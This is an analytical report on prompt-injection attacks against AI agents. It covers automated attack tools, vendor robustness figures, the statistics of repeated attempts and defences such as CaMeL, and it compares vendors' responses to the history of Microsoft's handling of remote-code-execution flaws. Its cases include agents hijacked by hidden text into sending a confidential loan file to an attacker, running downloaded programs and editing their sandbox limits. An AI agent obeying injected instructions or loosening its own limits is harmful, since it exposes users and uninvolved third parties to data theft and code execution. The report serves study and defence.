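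Their explanation is that once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to repeat the trick with different wording. Both tools have checks meant to encourage variety, but RL-Hammer's creators reported that it could satisfy its checks by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on these attacks may therefore see thousands of versions of a few tricks and remain vulnerable to others.

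To test this, He and colleagues had a language model sort the attacks by technique and score, from 0 to 1, how well the techniques collected so far explained a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2. The researchers then built an attack tool, PIPETTE, which earns an extra reward of 1 minus this score whenever an attack succeeds. The extra reward is close to 1 for a new technique and almost nothing for a familiar one. PIPETTE's score reached about 0.6.

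Agents trained with the full PIPETTE system did much better. Attackers who could rewrite their text over around 250 attempts hijacked at most 10% of the 40 tasks on any of the three models tested this way. Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before training. These are small models, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's attack tools may not get stuck in the same way. But a vendor's statement that it trained on thousands of successful attacks means little without some measure of how much those attacks differed from one another.

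### Robustness figures from September 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in OpenAI's own automated tests, up from 96.23%. It scored 99.99% on direct injections. Two other models in the family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, resisted 97.13% and 95.80% of indirect attacks, according to Cross, who took the figures from another blog's analysis.

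OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against GPT-Red and also uses GPT-Red to test it, so an outside test is more informative. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks in coding, tool-use and computer-use scenarios. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In another OpenAI test, an agent given a browsing task came across a message board with instructions to reveal private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time. GPT-6 Astra sometimes interacted with the board but never followed the instructions.

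Anthropic published its figures for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Most come from Shade, a Gray Swan tool that refines its attacks against the same scenarios used in the test, then makes 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls this deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers don't know exactly what setup they will meet, and repeated attempts may give them away. The safeguards in the table are mostly "probes", which inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them. Anthropic's own browser test allows ten attempts per scenario, and its safeguards include the auto mode classifier.

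| Model and test | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1, browser | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Fable 5.1, coding, older attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

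In the computer-use test, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded. The equivalent success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 were much higher. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. The attacks and scenarios may have changed between the tests, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

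The results for Opus 5 are a good reason not to consider prompt injection solved. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying the model was "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Less than two months later, Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded against the same model in 90.93% of coding attempts without safeguards. Opus 5 still did well in the browser, so both results can be accurate. But the older coding attacker had succeeded in only 2.68% of attempts against it in the same set of scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the stronger attacker for longer and on a wider range of attacks.

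Fable 5.1's coding figures include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier flags a request. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was against Opus 4.8. No attack worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous ones, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted them. The cybersecurity classifier was making the protection against prompt injection less effective, and Anthropic says it is working on the problem.

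Ranking vendors by these numbers could mislead, because the companies use different tests and report the results differently, as VentureBeat showed in a comparison of four companies' documents. Fable 5.1's 0.07% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. Neither figure measures the chance that a particular customer will suffer a hijack.

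### A hundred attempts at 1%

A low success rate can still be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, which means that the result of one doesn't change the odds of another. Each attempt then fails with probability 0.99, and two in a row fail with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. All 100 fail with probability 0.99^100, which is about 0.37. The chance that at least one succeeds is

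1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.07%, an attacker would need about 1,000 independent attempts for an even chance.

Real attempts aren't independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% within ten and more than 99% within 100.

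The main reason is that some targets are much easier than others. If one of 100 scenarios always falls to the attack and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who tries 100 times on a randomly chosen scenario still has only a 1% chance of success. Results for Shade's older coding attacker show a milder version of this pattern: it succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1 without safeguards, yet nine of the 40 scenarios survived all 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 9.26% chance of success, the chance of even one scenario surviving would have been less than one in a million.

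Attackers can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because they learn from their failures and rewrite the injected text. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right and a defender may notice the early ones.

The arithmetic changes again when many users' agents visit the same planted page. If 100 people send agents to a page that hijacks 1% of visitors, the average number of victims is one whether or not the attempts are independent, but independence affects how the victims are distributed. Most of the users may be running the same model, so a page that works on one agent is likely to work on others, and there may be no victims for weeks and then many at once. Cross describes an even less independent case from OpenAI's simulations, in which some injections made an agent copy the injected text into its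 own emails, files and Slack messages, where other agents could read it.

### Limits outside the model

Even a measured attack success rate of zero doesn't guarantee safety, because it applies only to the attacks tested. A developer who needs to be certain that a particular harm can't happen has to prevent it with ordinary software. David C suggests designing for the worst case by asking what would happen if the attacker had direct access to every tool the agent can use.

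He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads something from another party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger who sends an email can't open the recipient's files, so an agent that has just read that email shouldn't be able to either.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is a more elaborate design. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted content, but it can't use tools and only returns data, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before every tool call. A rule might let a confidential file go only to people who already have access to it.

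Suppose a user asks such an agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email. An attacker who plants text in the email can't add a step like "now download this program", because the model that writes the steps never reads the email. The attacker can still put a false account number in the invoice, so somebody has to write a rule that allows payments only to known suppliers. When a new supplier sends a genuine invoice, the software will stop and ask the user.

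CaMeL also can't easily handle tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads. "Do what my accountant asks in this email" is a reasonable request, but following it means taking instructions from content, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. Computer-use agents face this problem constantly because they usually look at the screen before deciding where to click, and the screen is untrusted content.

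Looser rules restrict agents less but also give less protection. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Under Meta's "rule of two", an agent should have at most two of these in any session without human approval. Fogel finds both ideas helpful but incomplete, and says researchers have already shown attacks that need only two. In Rehberger's demonstration, for example, his page would have taken over the machine even if the machine had held no private data.

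Fogel also warns that familiar controls can fail when an agent operates them. In some attacks, an allowlist helped the attacker because it had already approved the commands the attack needed. In others, the agent's output changed the limits of its sandbox. A limit outside the model only works if the agent can't edit it, and the list of permitted actions has to be short enough that none of them is useful to an attacker.

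Under the rule about dropping privileges, Claude could have read Rehberger's page but couldn't have started the "Support Tool" afterwards, however persuasive the page was. The same rule would stop an agent from installing a printer driver from the manufacturer's website, even if the user had asked it to. Users would have to install the driver themselves or approve the website beforehand as a source of programs.

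## How have software vendors handled reports of remote code execution?

Software vendors usually patch a flaw that lets a stranger run code without any help from the victim. They have been much slower when an attack uses a feature as designed and the victim has to click on something first. The best-documented such cases all involve Microsoft. It typically declined to act at first or asked users to be careful, and changed the product later, often after criminals or spies had started using the technique. The change took about two months in the fastest case and almost 27 years in the slowest.

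### Before and after the Gates memo

In the 1990s, an outsider who found a security flaw had little way to pressure the vendor except by threatening to embarrass it. Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993, published details of flaws whether or not a fix existed, an approach called full disclosure. This put users at risk, since attackers could read the list too, but it made flaws much harder for vendors to ignore.

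Microsoft patched flaws before 2002, but its critics thought it acted too late and too narrowly. In January 2002 The Register, a technology news site, complained that Microsoft had needed "years of grinding public humiliation" before it stopped malicious programs from launching automatically in Outlook, its email program. *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) quotes Dan Kusnetzky of the market-research firm IDC, who complained that Microsoft had patched individual programs without reconsidering the basic design that left them open to attack.

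Both were reacting to a memo that Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, had sent to all staff on 15 January 2002. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* traces the memo to a series of attacks that included "I Love You", Code Red and Nimda. I Love You spread in 2000 when people opened an email attachment, while Code Red attacked web servers directly in 2001, without anyone having to click. Gates told staff that when they faced a choice between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security".

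Over the following years a routine developed, now usually called coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the vendor prepares a patch, and the details come out at about the same time as the patch. Microsoft releases most Windows patches on the second Tuesday of each month. The researcher's main leverage is still the threat to publish anyway if the vendor refuses to fix the flaw or takes too long.

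### Log4Shell

The routine worked quickly in December 2021 with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j. Log4j is a free library, maintained by volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation, that Java programs use to keep logs. If a log message contained a certain kind of expression in curly brackets, a feature called lookups replaced it with a value, such as the version of Java in use. One type of lookup could fetch the value from another computer and run code included in the response.

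An attacker therefore only had to get a line of text into a program's log. Typing it into the name field of a login form might be enough, because many programs log failed logins. As in a prompt injection, the software treated data as instructions, and nobody running it had to approve anything.

Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team reported the flaw to Apache on 24 November. On 10 December, a day after the details became public, Apache released version 2.15.0, which switched off lookups in log messages by default and restricted remote lookups. Some unusual configurations were still exposed, so on 13 December Apache released version 2.16.0, which removed lookups from log messages altogether.

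Log4j had been working as designed, since its developers had added the remote lookup on purpose in 2013, but Apache still removed the feature. Very few programs needed to fetch anything through their log messages, so most users only had to update.

### ActiveX and the signing prompt

Vendors responded differently when the victim had to agree to something. ActiveX controls were small programs that a web page could send to Internet Explorer, Microsoft's browser. According to O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode*, a control had unrestricted access to the machine once the user had installed it, while Java applets, the rival technology, ran in a sandbox. Microsoft relied on a digital signature system called Authenticode, in which a publisher signed a control, the browser displayed the publisher's name, and the user decided whether to install it.

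On 17 June 1996 the programmer Fred McLain posted a control called Exploder, which shut down Windows 95 and, on some machines, switched off the power. In August he gave it a valid signature using a certificate from VeriSign. Signatures didn't stop a control from doing damage, but Microsoft's *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996) defended the signing system because it let victims identify who was responsible.

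On 28 January 1997, the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, demonstrated on television an ActiveX control that looked for the finance program Quicken on a web page visitor's computer and added an unauthorized payment. *Electronic Funds Transfer without stealing PIN/TAN* (Weber-Wulff, 1997) relayed a newspaper report that visiting the page was enough. A later news report, *ActiveX used as hacking tool*, specified that the control was unsigned and that the user first had to accept it despite a warning.

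Microsoft put a "Security Advisor" on its website and warned users to be careful about what they downloaded, as American Banker's *Internet Banking Hits Another Security Snag* reported. Some observers told the magazine that verbal cautions were not enough. *It is time to break Authenticode* (1997), posted to a mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts, called Microsoft's reply arrogant and proposed stealing a major publisher's signing key to prove the point. A contributor to RISKS Digest objected, more practically, that a victim might have no record of what the control had done. Knowing the publisher's name isn't much use without that evidence.

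Four months after the broadcast, Microsoft (1997) announced "security zones", which let people apply stricter rules to the public internet than to their company's network. Administrators could also choose which publishers' controls were allowed to run. These were improvements, but users still often had to decide whether to run an unfamiliar control. In 2001, after VeriSign wrongly issued certificates in Microsoft's name, Microsoft warned that "even a security-conscious user" might agree to run a program signed with one.

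### Office macros, 1995 to 2022

A macro is a small program stored in a document, usually to automate a repetitive task. In September 1995, The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* reported a virus that spread through macros in Word documents. Until then, people had assumed that only programs could carry viruses. Microsoft had unwittingly been distributing the virus on a CD-ROM for hardware manufacturers. Michael Hebert, a Microsoft product manager, called it "a wake-up call" and pointed out that the same thing could happen to many other applications.

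Microsoft first offered a tool that scanned only for the Concept virus, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Word Macro Viruses*. Newer versions of Word also warned users when a document contained macros. A warning with a button to continue then remained the standard protection for more than two decades. Martin (2016), in *Throwback Thursday*, describes a new option in Office 2016 that let organisations block macros from the internet completely. Microsoft added it because macro malware was rising again, but left it off by default. Sophos notes in *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again* that turning it on wasn't straightforward for small businesses and home users, who were the least likely to have a security team.

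In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block these macros by default, for a reason that would also have applied in the 1990s. Kellie Eickmeyer of Microsoft, quoted by Thurrott, explained that users saw a warning but could "still decide to enable the macros by clicking a button", and that attackers took advantage of this.

Microsoft began blocking macros from the internet by default in a preview version of Office on 12 April 2022. On 7 July it withdrew the block from the main version "based on feedback", according to an announcement reproduced in AskWoody's *Dear Microsoft don't give up on this please*. It resumed the change on 27 July. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, slower-moving business versions got the block in January 2023, and the planning program Project got it in August 2024.

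Windows attaches a label called Mark of the Web to files from the internet, and Office refuses to run macros in files that have it, whether or not the macros are malicious. The new warning has no button to continue, so a user who wants to run the macro must open the file's properties and tick "Unblock", which is easy but takes more thought than a click. Macros in a company's own files still work, so Microsoft closed the main route of attack without removing the feature.

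### Dynamic Data Exchange in Word

Dynamic Data Exchange (DDE) is an old Windows method for passing data between programs, for example to keep a table in a document up to date. Etienne Stalmans and Saif El-Sherei of the security company SensePost found that an attacker could use DDE in a Word document to start any program. The document contains a hidden field with the program's name and the commands to give it. When the victim opens the document, Word shows a prompt to update the document's links, then another to start the program. If the victim accepts both, the attacker's commands run.

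According to *Macro-less Code Exec in MSWord* (2017), Stalmans and El-Sherei told Microsoft on 23 August 2017 that Word could run code without macros, and Microsoft reproduced the problem the same day. On 26 September Microsoft replied that the behaviour was a feature, that it would take no further action, and that it would consider a change in the next version. Stalmans and El-Sherei published their findings on 9 October.

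Microsoft had a reasonable case, since the feature worked as intended and the victim had to agree to two prompts. But an attacker could make the second prompt look harmless by changing the wording of the field, and, as Sophos pointed out, people hadn't learned to associate either prompt with malware. Even a user who had learned to distrust macros could be fooled by this attack.

Kolšek (2017) reports in *0patching the Office DDE / DDEAUTO Vulnerability* that attackers began using the technique within days of its publication. His company sells small unofficial patches, so he benefits when Microsoft leaves a flaw unpatched. On 8 November, Microsoft (2017) published an advisory with instructions for switching off automatic updates of linked data. For some programs this meant editing the Windows registry, a database of settings. Few ordinary users would have tried this, and Microsoft warned that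 a mistake could force users to reinstall the operating system.

On 12 December, 111 days after the first report, Microsoft released an update that disabled DDE in Word by default. Kolšek celebrated in *42 Days After Our Micropatch* (2017), telling readers they could now call the DDE issue a vulnerability. Excel depended on DDE to open documents, so Microsoft couldn't simply disable it there. In January 2018, it gave Excel users a setting to control DDE instead.

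Microsoft's refusal delayed a fix and also gave Stalmans and El-Sherei little reason to keep their findings private. Researchers generally keep quiet while a vendor prepares a patch, but Microsoft had said it wouldn't take any action. When the two researchers published, they alerted defenders and attackers at the same time, and no official update existed.

### Follina

Follina (CVE-2022-30190) is a flaw involving a Windows program that collects information for Microsoft's support staff. A malicious Word document could use this program to run commands without macros.

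In April 2022 a researcher known as CrazymanArmy sent Microsoft evidence that attackers were exploiting the Follina vulnerability. Microsoft closed the report nine days later, according to Graham Cluley's *Follina. Unpatched Microsoft Office zero-day vulnerability exploited in the wild*. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft called it "not a security related issue". On 27 May another researcher drew public attention to a second malicious document. Microsoft assigned a CVE on 30 May and released a patch on 14 June, only 18 days after the issue became public, according to AhnLab's *Analysis Report on Follina (CVE-2022-30190) Vulnerability*.

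User consent is a weaker defense for Follina than for DDE. Rapid7 explains that Microsoft's severity score of 7.8 assumed some action by the user. But Cluley reported that previewing the file could be enough to trigger the attack, and someone who only previews a file hasn't agreed to run anything. The idea wasn't entirely new, since Rapid7 traces it to a 2020 academic paper.

Criticism continued after the patch. The Record's *Debate rages over Microsoft vulnerability practices after Follina, Azure issues* reported that security experts were also unhappy with how Microsoft had responded to several other vulnerability reports.

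### The immutable laws and the servicing criteria

Microsoft has also given general reasons for declining reports, and they are better than you might expect from its record in individual cases. Microsoft's *10 Immutable Laws of Security*, first published in 2000, divides the reports it receives into three groups. Some describe a flaw in a product, which Microsoft patches. Others describe a mistake someone made in using the product. Many fall in between and describe real security problems that don't result from a flaw in the product and that no vendor can fix "because they result from the way computers work".

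According to the first of Microsoft's "10 Immutable Laws of Security", once an attacker has persuaded you to run a program, "it's not your computer anymore". Microsoft argues that people should be as careful about running software as they would be about eating a sandwich from a stranger in the street. The argument is strong, because a computer has to run the programs its owner chooses and can't always detect a bad choice.

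But the law partly described Windows at the time. Microsoft's *Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 1* explains that on Windows 98 any program had full control of the computer, whereas Windows NT 4.0 could restrict programs if the user didn't run them as an administrator. The damage a bad choice could do therefore depended on Microsoft's design. Microsoft's *Ten Immutable Laws Of Security (Version 2.0)* softens the first law slightly, saying that the machine is "not solely your computer anymore".

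Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows are a more exact version of the same idea. "Servicing" means releasing a security update or official guidance. A draft appeared on 12 June 2018, as The Register's *Microsoft reveals which Windows bugs it might decide not to fix* (2018) reported, and the final version followed on 10 September. Microsoft said that it wanted researchers and customers to know what to expect. It asks two questions about each report:

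1. Does the flaw defeat the purpose of a security boundary or security feature?
2. Is it severe enough?

If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to fix the problem in supported versions of Windows. If either is no, by default it only considers a change for a future version, although it can make exceptions. A problem that Microsoft declines to fix under these rules may still be real, and Microsoft may still fix it later.

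The answer to the first question depends on what Microsoft has promised, which can matter more than what the attacker achieves. The October 2024 version, for example, listed two features that stop unapproved programs from running. Microsoft intended to fix ways around Windows Defender Application Control but not ways around AppLocker, even though a program that got past either would do the same harm. An administrator who has read the list can choose Windows Defender Application Control, but most Windows users have probably never heard of the list.

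Microsoft calls AppLocker and Mark of the Web "defense-in-depth" features, which help against an attack but can't reliably stop it. Microsoft argues that bypassing one isn't a direct risk by itself, because the attacker must also break a security boundary or trick a person.

Anthropic reasoned much as Microsoft did when it told Rehberger that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is best-effort and doesn't guarantee security. The approval list that CodeAnt bypassed through Finder was closer to a security boundary, and Anthropic fixed it. However, Microsoft's argument assumes that some other defense still protects the computer from the attacker, and there is none when Claude Code runs in auto mode without a sandbox.

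### Shortcut files

Microsoft applied its criteria to a dispute over Windows shortcuts, which are files that open a program or document. A shortcut can contain a command, which users can check in the file's properties. But Windows displayed only the first 260 characters of it, and attackers filled that space with blanks to hide the harmful part.

Zero Day Initiative, the security company Trend Micro's programme for buying and reporting flaws, told Microsoft on 20 September 2024 about a flaw in how Windows displays shortcut files that could allow remote code execution. A week later, Microsoft decided that the flaw didn't meet its bar for servicing. It reached the same conclusion on 3 March 2025 after reviewing more information, according to the timeline in Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Microsoft Windows LNK File UI Misrepresentation Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). Trend Micro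 published its findings on 18 March. It had found almost a thousand malicious shortcuts, some from as early as 2017, and linked the technique to 11 state-backed groups from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China.

Microsoft told SecurityWeek that people don't usually inspect a file's properties and that its antivirus software could detect the technique. Kolšek at first agreed that there was little to fix. He explains in *Microsoft Silently Patched CVE-2025-9491* (2025) that he changed his mind when he realised Windows was showing only part of the command, so even an expert who checked carefully would see something different from what the computer would run.

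Zero Day Initiative, rather than Microsoft, assigned the CVE in August 2025. The record, CVE Program's *Microsoft Windows LNK File UI Misrepresentation Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), contains a severity score of 7.0 (high) from Zero Day Initiative and one of 3.3 (low) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. They agreed about what the flaw was, but Zero Day Initiative scored the harm from running the attacker's command, while CISA apparently scored only the misleading display.

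On 1 November 2025, after researchers had found the trick in attacks on Hungarian and Belgian diplomats, Microsoft published guidance saying that it "does not consider this a vulnerability", because users had to open the file themselves and Windows already warned them about this type of file. Yet Microsoft had already started changing Windows to show the whole command. Kolšek dates the first of these changes to June 2025, with a gradual rollout, while CISA's note in the CVE record mentions Windows 11 25H2 and the October 2025 updates to two other versions.

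This fix helps only people who look at a shortcut's properties before opening it. Kolšek's own patch cuts the command off at 260 characters and displays a warning when someone opens the file from Windows Explorer. He says it would break all the malicious shortcuts Trend Micro found, though an attacker could write shorter commands.

The argument resumed in February 2026, when the researcher Wietze Beukema presented new ways to disguise Windows shortcuts. Microsoft declined to treat them as vulnerabilities because they required the user to act and did not cross a security boundary, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft Says New Windows LNK Spoofing Techniques Do Not Qualify*. Beukema replied, in remarks reposted in *Microsoft new Windows LNK spoofing issues aren't vulnerabilities*, that attackers like shortcuts because users "quickly click through these sorts of warnings".

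In the same month, Microsoft patched CVE-2026-21510, which attackers were already using. The victim again had to click, this time on a link, but the attacker's content then ran with no warning or consent dialog (Krebs on Security, 2026). SANS Internet Storm Center's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday* (2026) describes two similar flaws that Microsoft patched the same day. Microsoft was therefore willing to patch a flaw that required a click. The clearest difference from Beukema's shortcuts is that Windows had failed to give the warning.

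### How long each change took

| Case | First answer | What came before the change | Main change | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveX controls | Signatures make publishers accountable | Public demonstrations | Security zones and administrator controls; prompts remained | About a year from the Exploder control |
| Office macros | A tool against one virus, then a warning | Decades of macro malware | Blocked by default in files from the internet | Almost 27 years from the first Word macro virus |
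| DDE in Word | A feature; no further action | Publication, then real attacks | Disabled by default | 111 days from the report |
| Log4Shell | Accepted as a vulnerability | A private report, then publication | Feature restricted, then removed from log messages | 16 days to the restriction, 19 to the removal |
| Follina | Not a security issue | A second malicious file, made public | Patched | About two months from the report |
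| Shortcut files | Below the bar for servicing | Publication and evidence of spying | Full command displayed; still not called a vulnerability | About 9 to 13 months from the report |

Microsoft initially refuses reports less often than these examples suggest, because they are all well-known disputes, and a flaw that Microsoft confirms in a day and patches the next month rarely gets much attention.

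### How do agent hijacks compare?

Agent hijacks work only some of the time. Log4Shell was far more predictable, since the same text would trigger the same lookup on the same vulnerable set-up. But the DDE attack was also unreliable, because one victim might click "yes" twice and another might close the document. Criminals used it anyway, and Microsoft eventually disabled the feature. With an agent, more of the uncertainty is inside the vendor's own software, but that doesn't make the attack less serious than a booby-trapped document that only some people fall for.

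Hijacks are more like macros than Log4Shell when it comes to patching. A vendor can't remove an agent's ability to act on what it reads, whereas Apache could remove lookups from log messages. Microsoft couldn't remove macros either, because too many businesses relied on them, so it blocked them based on where the file came from. An agent's developer could similarly prevent the agent from running any program it downloaded during a task.

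But an agent could undo some of these protections. Office's block works because ticking "Unblock" is a nuisance for a person. A computer-use agent can open the properties window and tick the box in a few seconds, and it may do so as a step in its task. In Rehberger's demonstration, Claude made a downloaded file executable on Linux by changing its permissions. To stop an agent, the block would have to be one that the agent couldn't remove.

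Hijacking an agent also requires less of the user than DDE or malicious macros did. Those victims opened the attacker's document and clicked past at least one prompt. Someone who asks an agent to compare prices may never see the page that hijacks it, and if the agent works without asking for approval, there is no prompt to click past. Judged by Microsoft's decisions of February 2026, such a hijack looks more like the flaws the company patched, where no proper warning appeared, than like Beukema's shortcuts.

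A vendor could reply that the user consented earlier, by choosing to let the agent work unattended. Similarly, once someone enables the macros in a document, Office treats that document as trusted and keeps running them. But that decision covers one document, which the user has at least opened, whereas consent to an unattended agent covers every page and file it comes across, including ones an attacker hasn't written yet.

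The comparison with DDE is closer when an agent does ask for approval. Stalmans and El-Sherei could make Word's second prompt look harmless by changing text the attacker controlled. An agent's request may have the same weakness if the hijacked model writes the description the user reads. A prompt that displays the exact command is safer, but only for users who understand the command.

The biggest difference is that in a hijack, the vendor controls the part that fails. Microsoft's first law is about an attacker who persuades a user to run a program. Microsoft can make its warnings clearer, but it can't control what users decide, so it has some reason to treat their decisions as outside the product. In a hijack, the attacker manipulates a model that the vendor trained. The vendor can retrain the model, put checks around it or replace it, even if none of these makes it completely reliable.

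A vendor often controls only part of the system. After Apache fixed Log4j, every company that had built the library into a product still had to install the new version. Similarly, Anthropic can improve Claude, but a developer who uses the model decides whether to give it a command line and whether to isolate it from the rest of the computer. Products such as Claude Code are simpler because Anthropic makes both the model and the software around it.

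Real attacks strongly influenced when Microsoft acted on DDE and Follina. All 16 agent cases described earlier were researchers' demonstrations. They give an AI vendor less reason for urgency than Microsoft had by November 2017, but they don't show that attackers haven't targeted agents. Some of the malicious shortcuts dated from seven years before Zero Day Initiative reported the trick to Microsoft, and a hijacked agent may be just as hard to detect, since Guan's attack on GitHub agents left few obvious traces. A vendor that waits for proof of real attacks may then have little time to respond. Criminals were using DDE within days of its publication, and Word users waited another two months for the update.

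## Is a warning a defensible answer when an agent can run code?

A warning is a good answer if the person who reads it can avoid the harm without giving up what the product is for, and if nobody else suffers when they get it wrong. A developer who runs an agent in a disposable virtual machine is usually in that position, but an office worker whose agent can open their mailbox usually isn't. Experiments suggest that most people don't notice when an agent has been hijacked, though they do better when they see a request that plainly describes what will happen.

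### The case for releasing with a warning

At its strongest, the vendors' defence goes like this:

1. The vendor has disclosed the weakness, so people can decide for themselves whether to use the agent.
2. People differ in how much risk they can bear, and the vendor can't judge that for them.
3. An early release exposes problems while the damage is still small.
4. The vendor keeps improving its defences.
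5. People fall for email scams too, and nobody wants to shut down email until that stops.

Disclosure is valuable because it gives people the chance to refuse the risk. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, calls Anthropic's warnings honest, because the company can filter out attacks but can't guarantee that none will get through. He is also a good example of why people should have some choice. He has written about prompt injection for years and admits that some of his own uses of Claude Code "could cause havoc" if an attack succeeded, so Anthropic could not fairly be accused of misleading him about the risk.

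In October 2024, Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* argued for releasing computer use early, in a fairly weak model, and starting to deal with safety issues "before the stakes are too high", rather than first adding it to a model with much more serious risks. Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of computer use on which people generally score 70–75%, so few people would have trusted it with their bank account. Outsiders also found problems quickly. Rehberger's demonstration appeared within days and harmed no one.

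Defences have improved since then. In Anthropic's August 2025 tests, quoted in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025), 23.6% of attacks succeeded against the browser extension working autonomously. Anthropic's mitigations reduced that to 11.2%, which Willison called a "catastrophic failure rate". A year later, Claude Fable 5.1 resisted every attack in Anthropic's browser tests with safeguards on. The tests weren't the same, but it would be hard to argue that Anthropic had used its warning as an excuse to do nothing.

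### What the defence leaves out

The comparison with scams is the weakest part of the argument. Someone who receives a scam email can see it, but when an attacker deceives an agent's model, the user may see nothing. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adds that when people delegate a job, they ask whether it is done rather than whether it is safe.

In January 2026, PromptArmor showed how little a user might see of an attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday work. The victim uploaded a Word document with instructions in white one-point type on a white background. Cowork then sent a confidential loan file to the attacker without asking for approval. A user who opened the record of commands would have seen an upload to Anthropic's own address. The main clue was that the access key in the command belonged to someone else, and few office workers would know to check that.

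Anthropic's advice at the time included watching Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison thought it unfair to ask this of people who don't program. Anthropic's first response to PromptArmor also stressed monitoring by users, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, but the company then confirmed it planned to update Cowork's virtual machine. Evidently, it could change the product as well as warn users.

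Using an agent safely can also mean not using it as the vendor advertises. PromptArmor pointed out that Anthropic told Cowork users to avoid giving it sensitive files, such as financial documents, while encouraging them to let it organise their desktops. Many people keep financial documents on their desktops. They could move those files to another folder first, but then they'd be doing part of the job they wanted Cowork to do.

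Default settings cause a similar problem. PromptArmor set up Google's Antigravity with the recommended settings, which let the agent decide when a person should review its plans and commands. One of Antigravity's main features is running several agents at once, mostly in the background. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI risks, complained that many AI companies choose a disclaimer "rather than mitigating the core issues", and thought it "extremely implausible" that users would check every action and keep sensitive data away from the agent. Google had by then said that it was working on fixes, so the disclaimer wasn't its whole answer. Still, a vendor can hardly blame users for accepting the settings it recommends.

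Anthropic was more careful with its Chrome extension in 2025. By default, the extension asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data, and Anthropic recommended against letting it work without supervision. Willison called this the most open-eyed approach he had seen, but he still didn't think end users could make good decisions about the risks. Anthropic has since moved towards asking users fewer questions by default. In October 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on three of its plans.

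Prompt injection can also harm people who never chose to use an agent. The loan file in PromptArmor's test contained parts of Social Security numbers. In a real estate office, those numbers would belong to clients, who had seen no warning and might not know that the office used Cowork. A hijacked Cowork can also send messages as the user, as Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* notes, so the next victim could be a colleague who trusts the sender. Rewording the warning wouldn't solve this, because users can accept a risk to their own files but not on behalf of other people.

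### When early release becomes routine

Anthropic's argument about low stakes was mainly about catastrophic risks from future models and which generation of models should get computer use first. It is a sensible argument for a trial, but it barely addresses how much an ordinary customer could lose, and it gets weaker as people trust agents with more important work. An agent that handles insurance claims puts much more at risk than the one that scored 14.9%.

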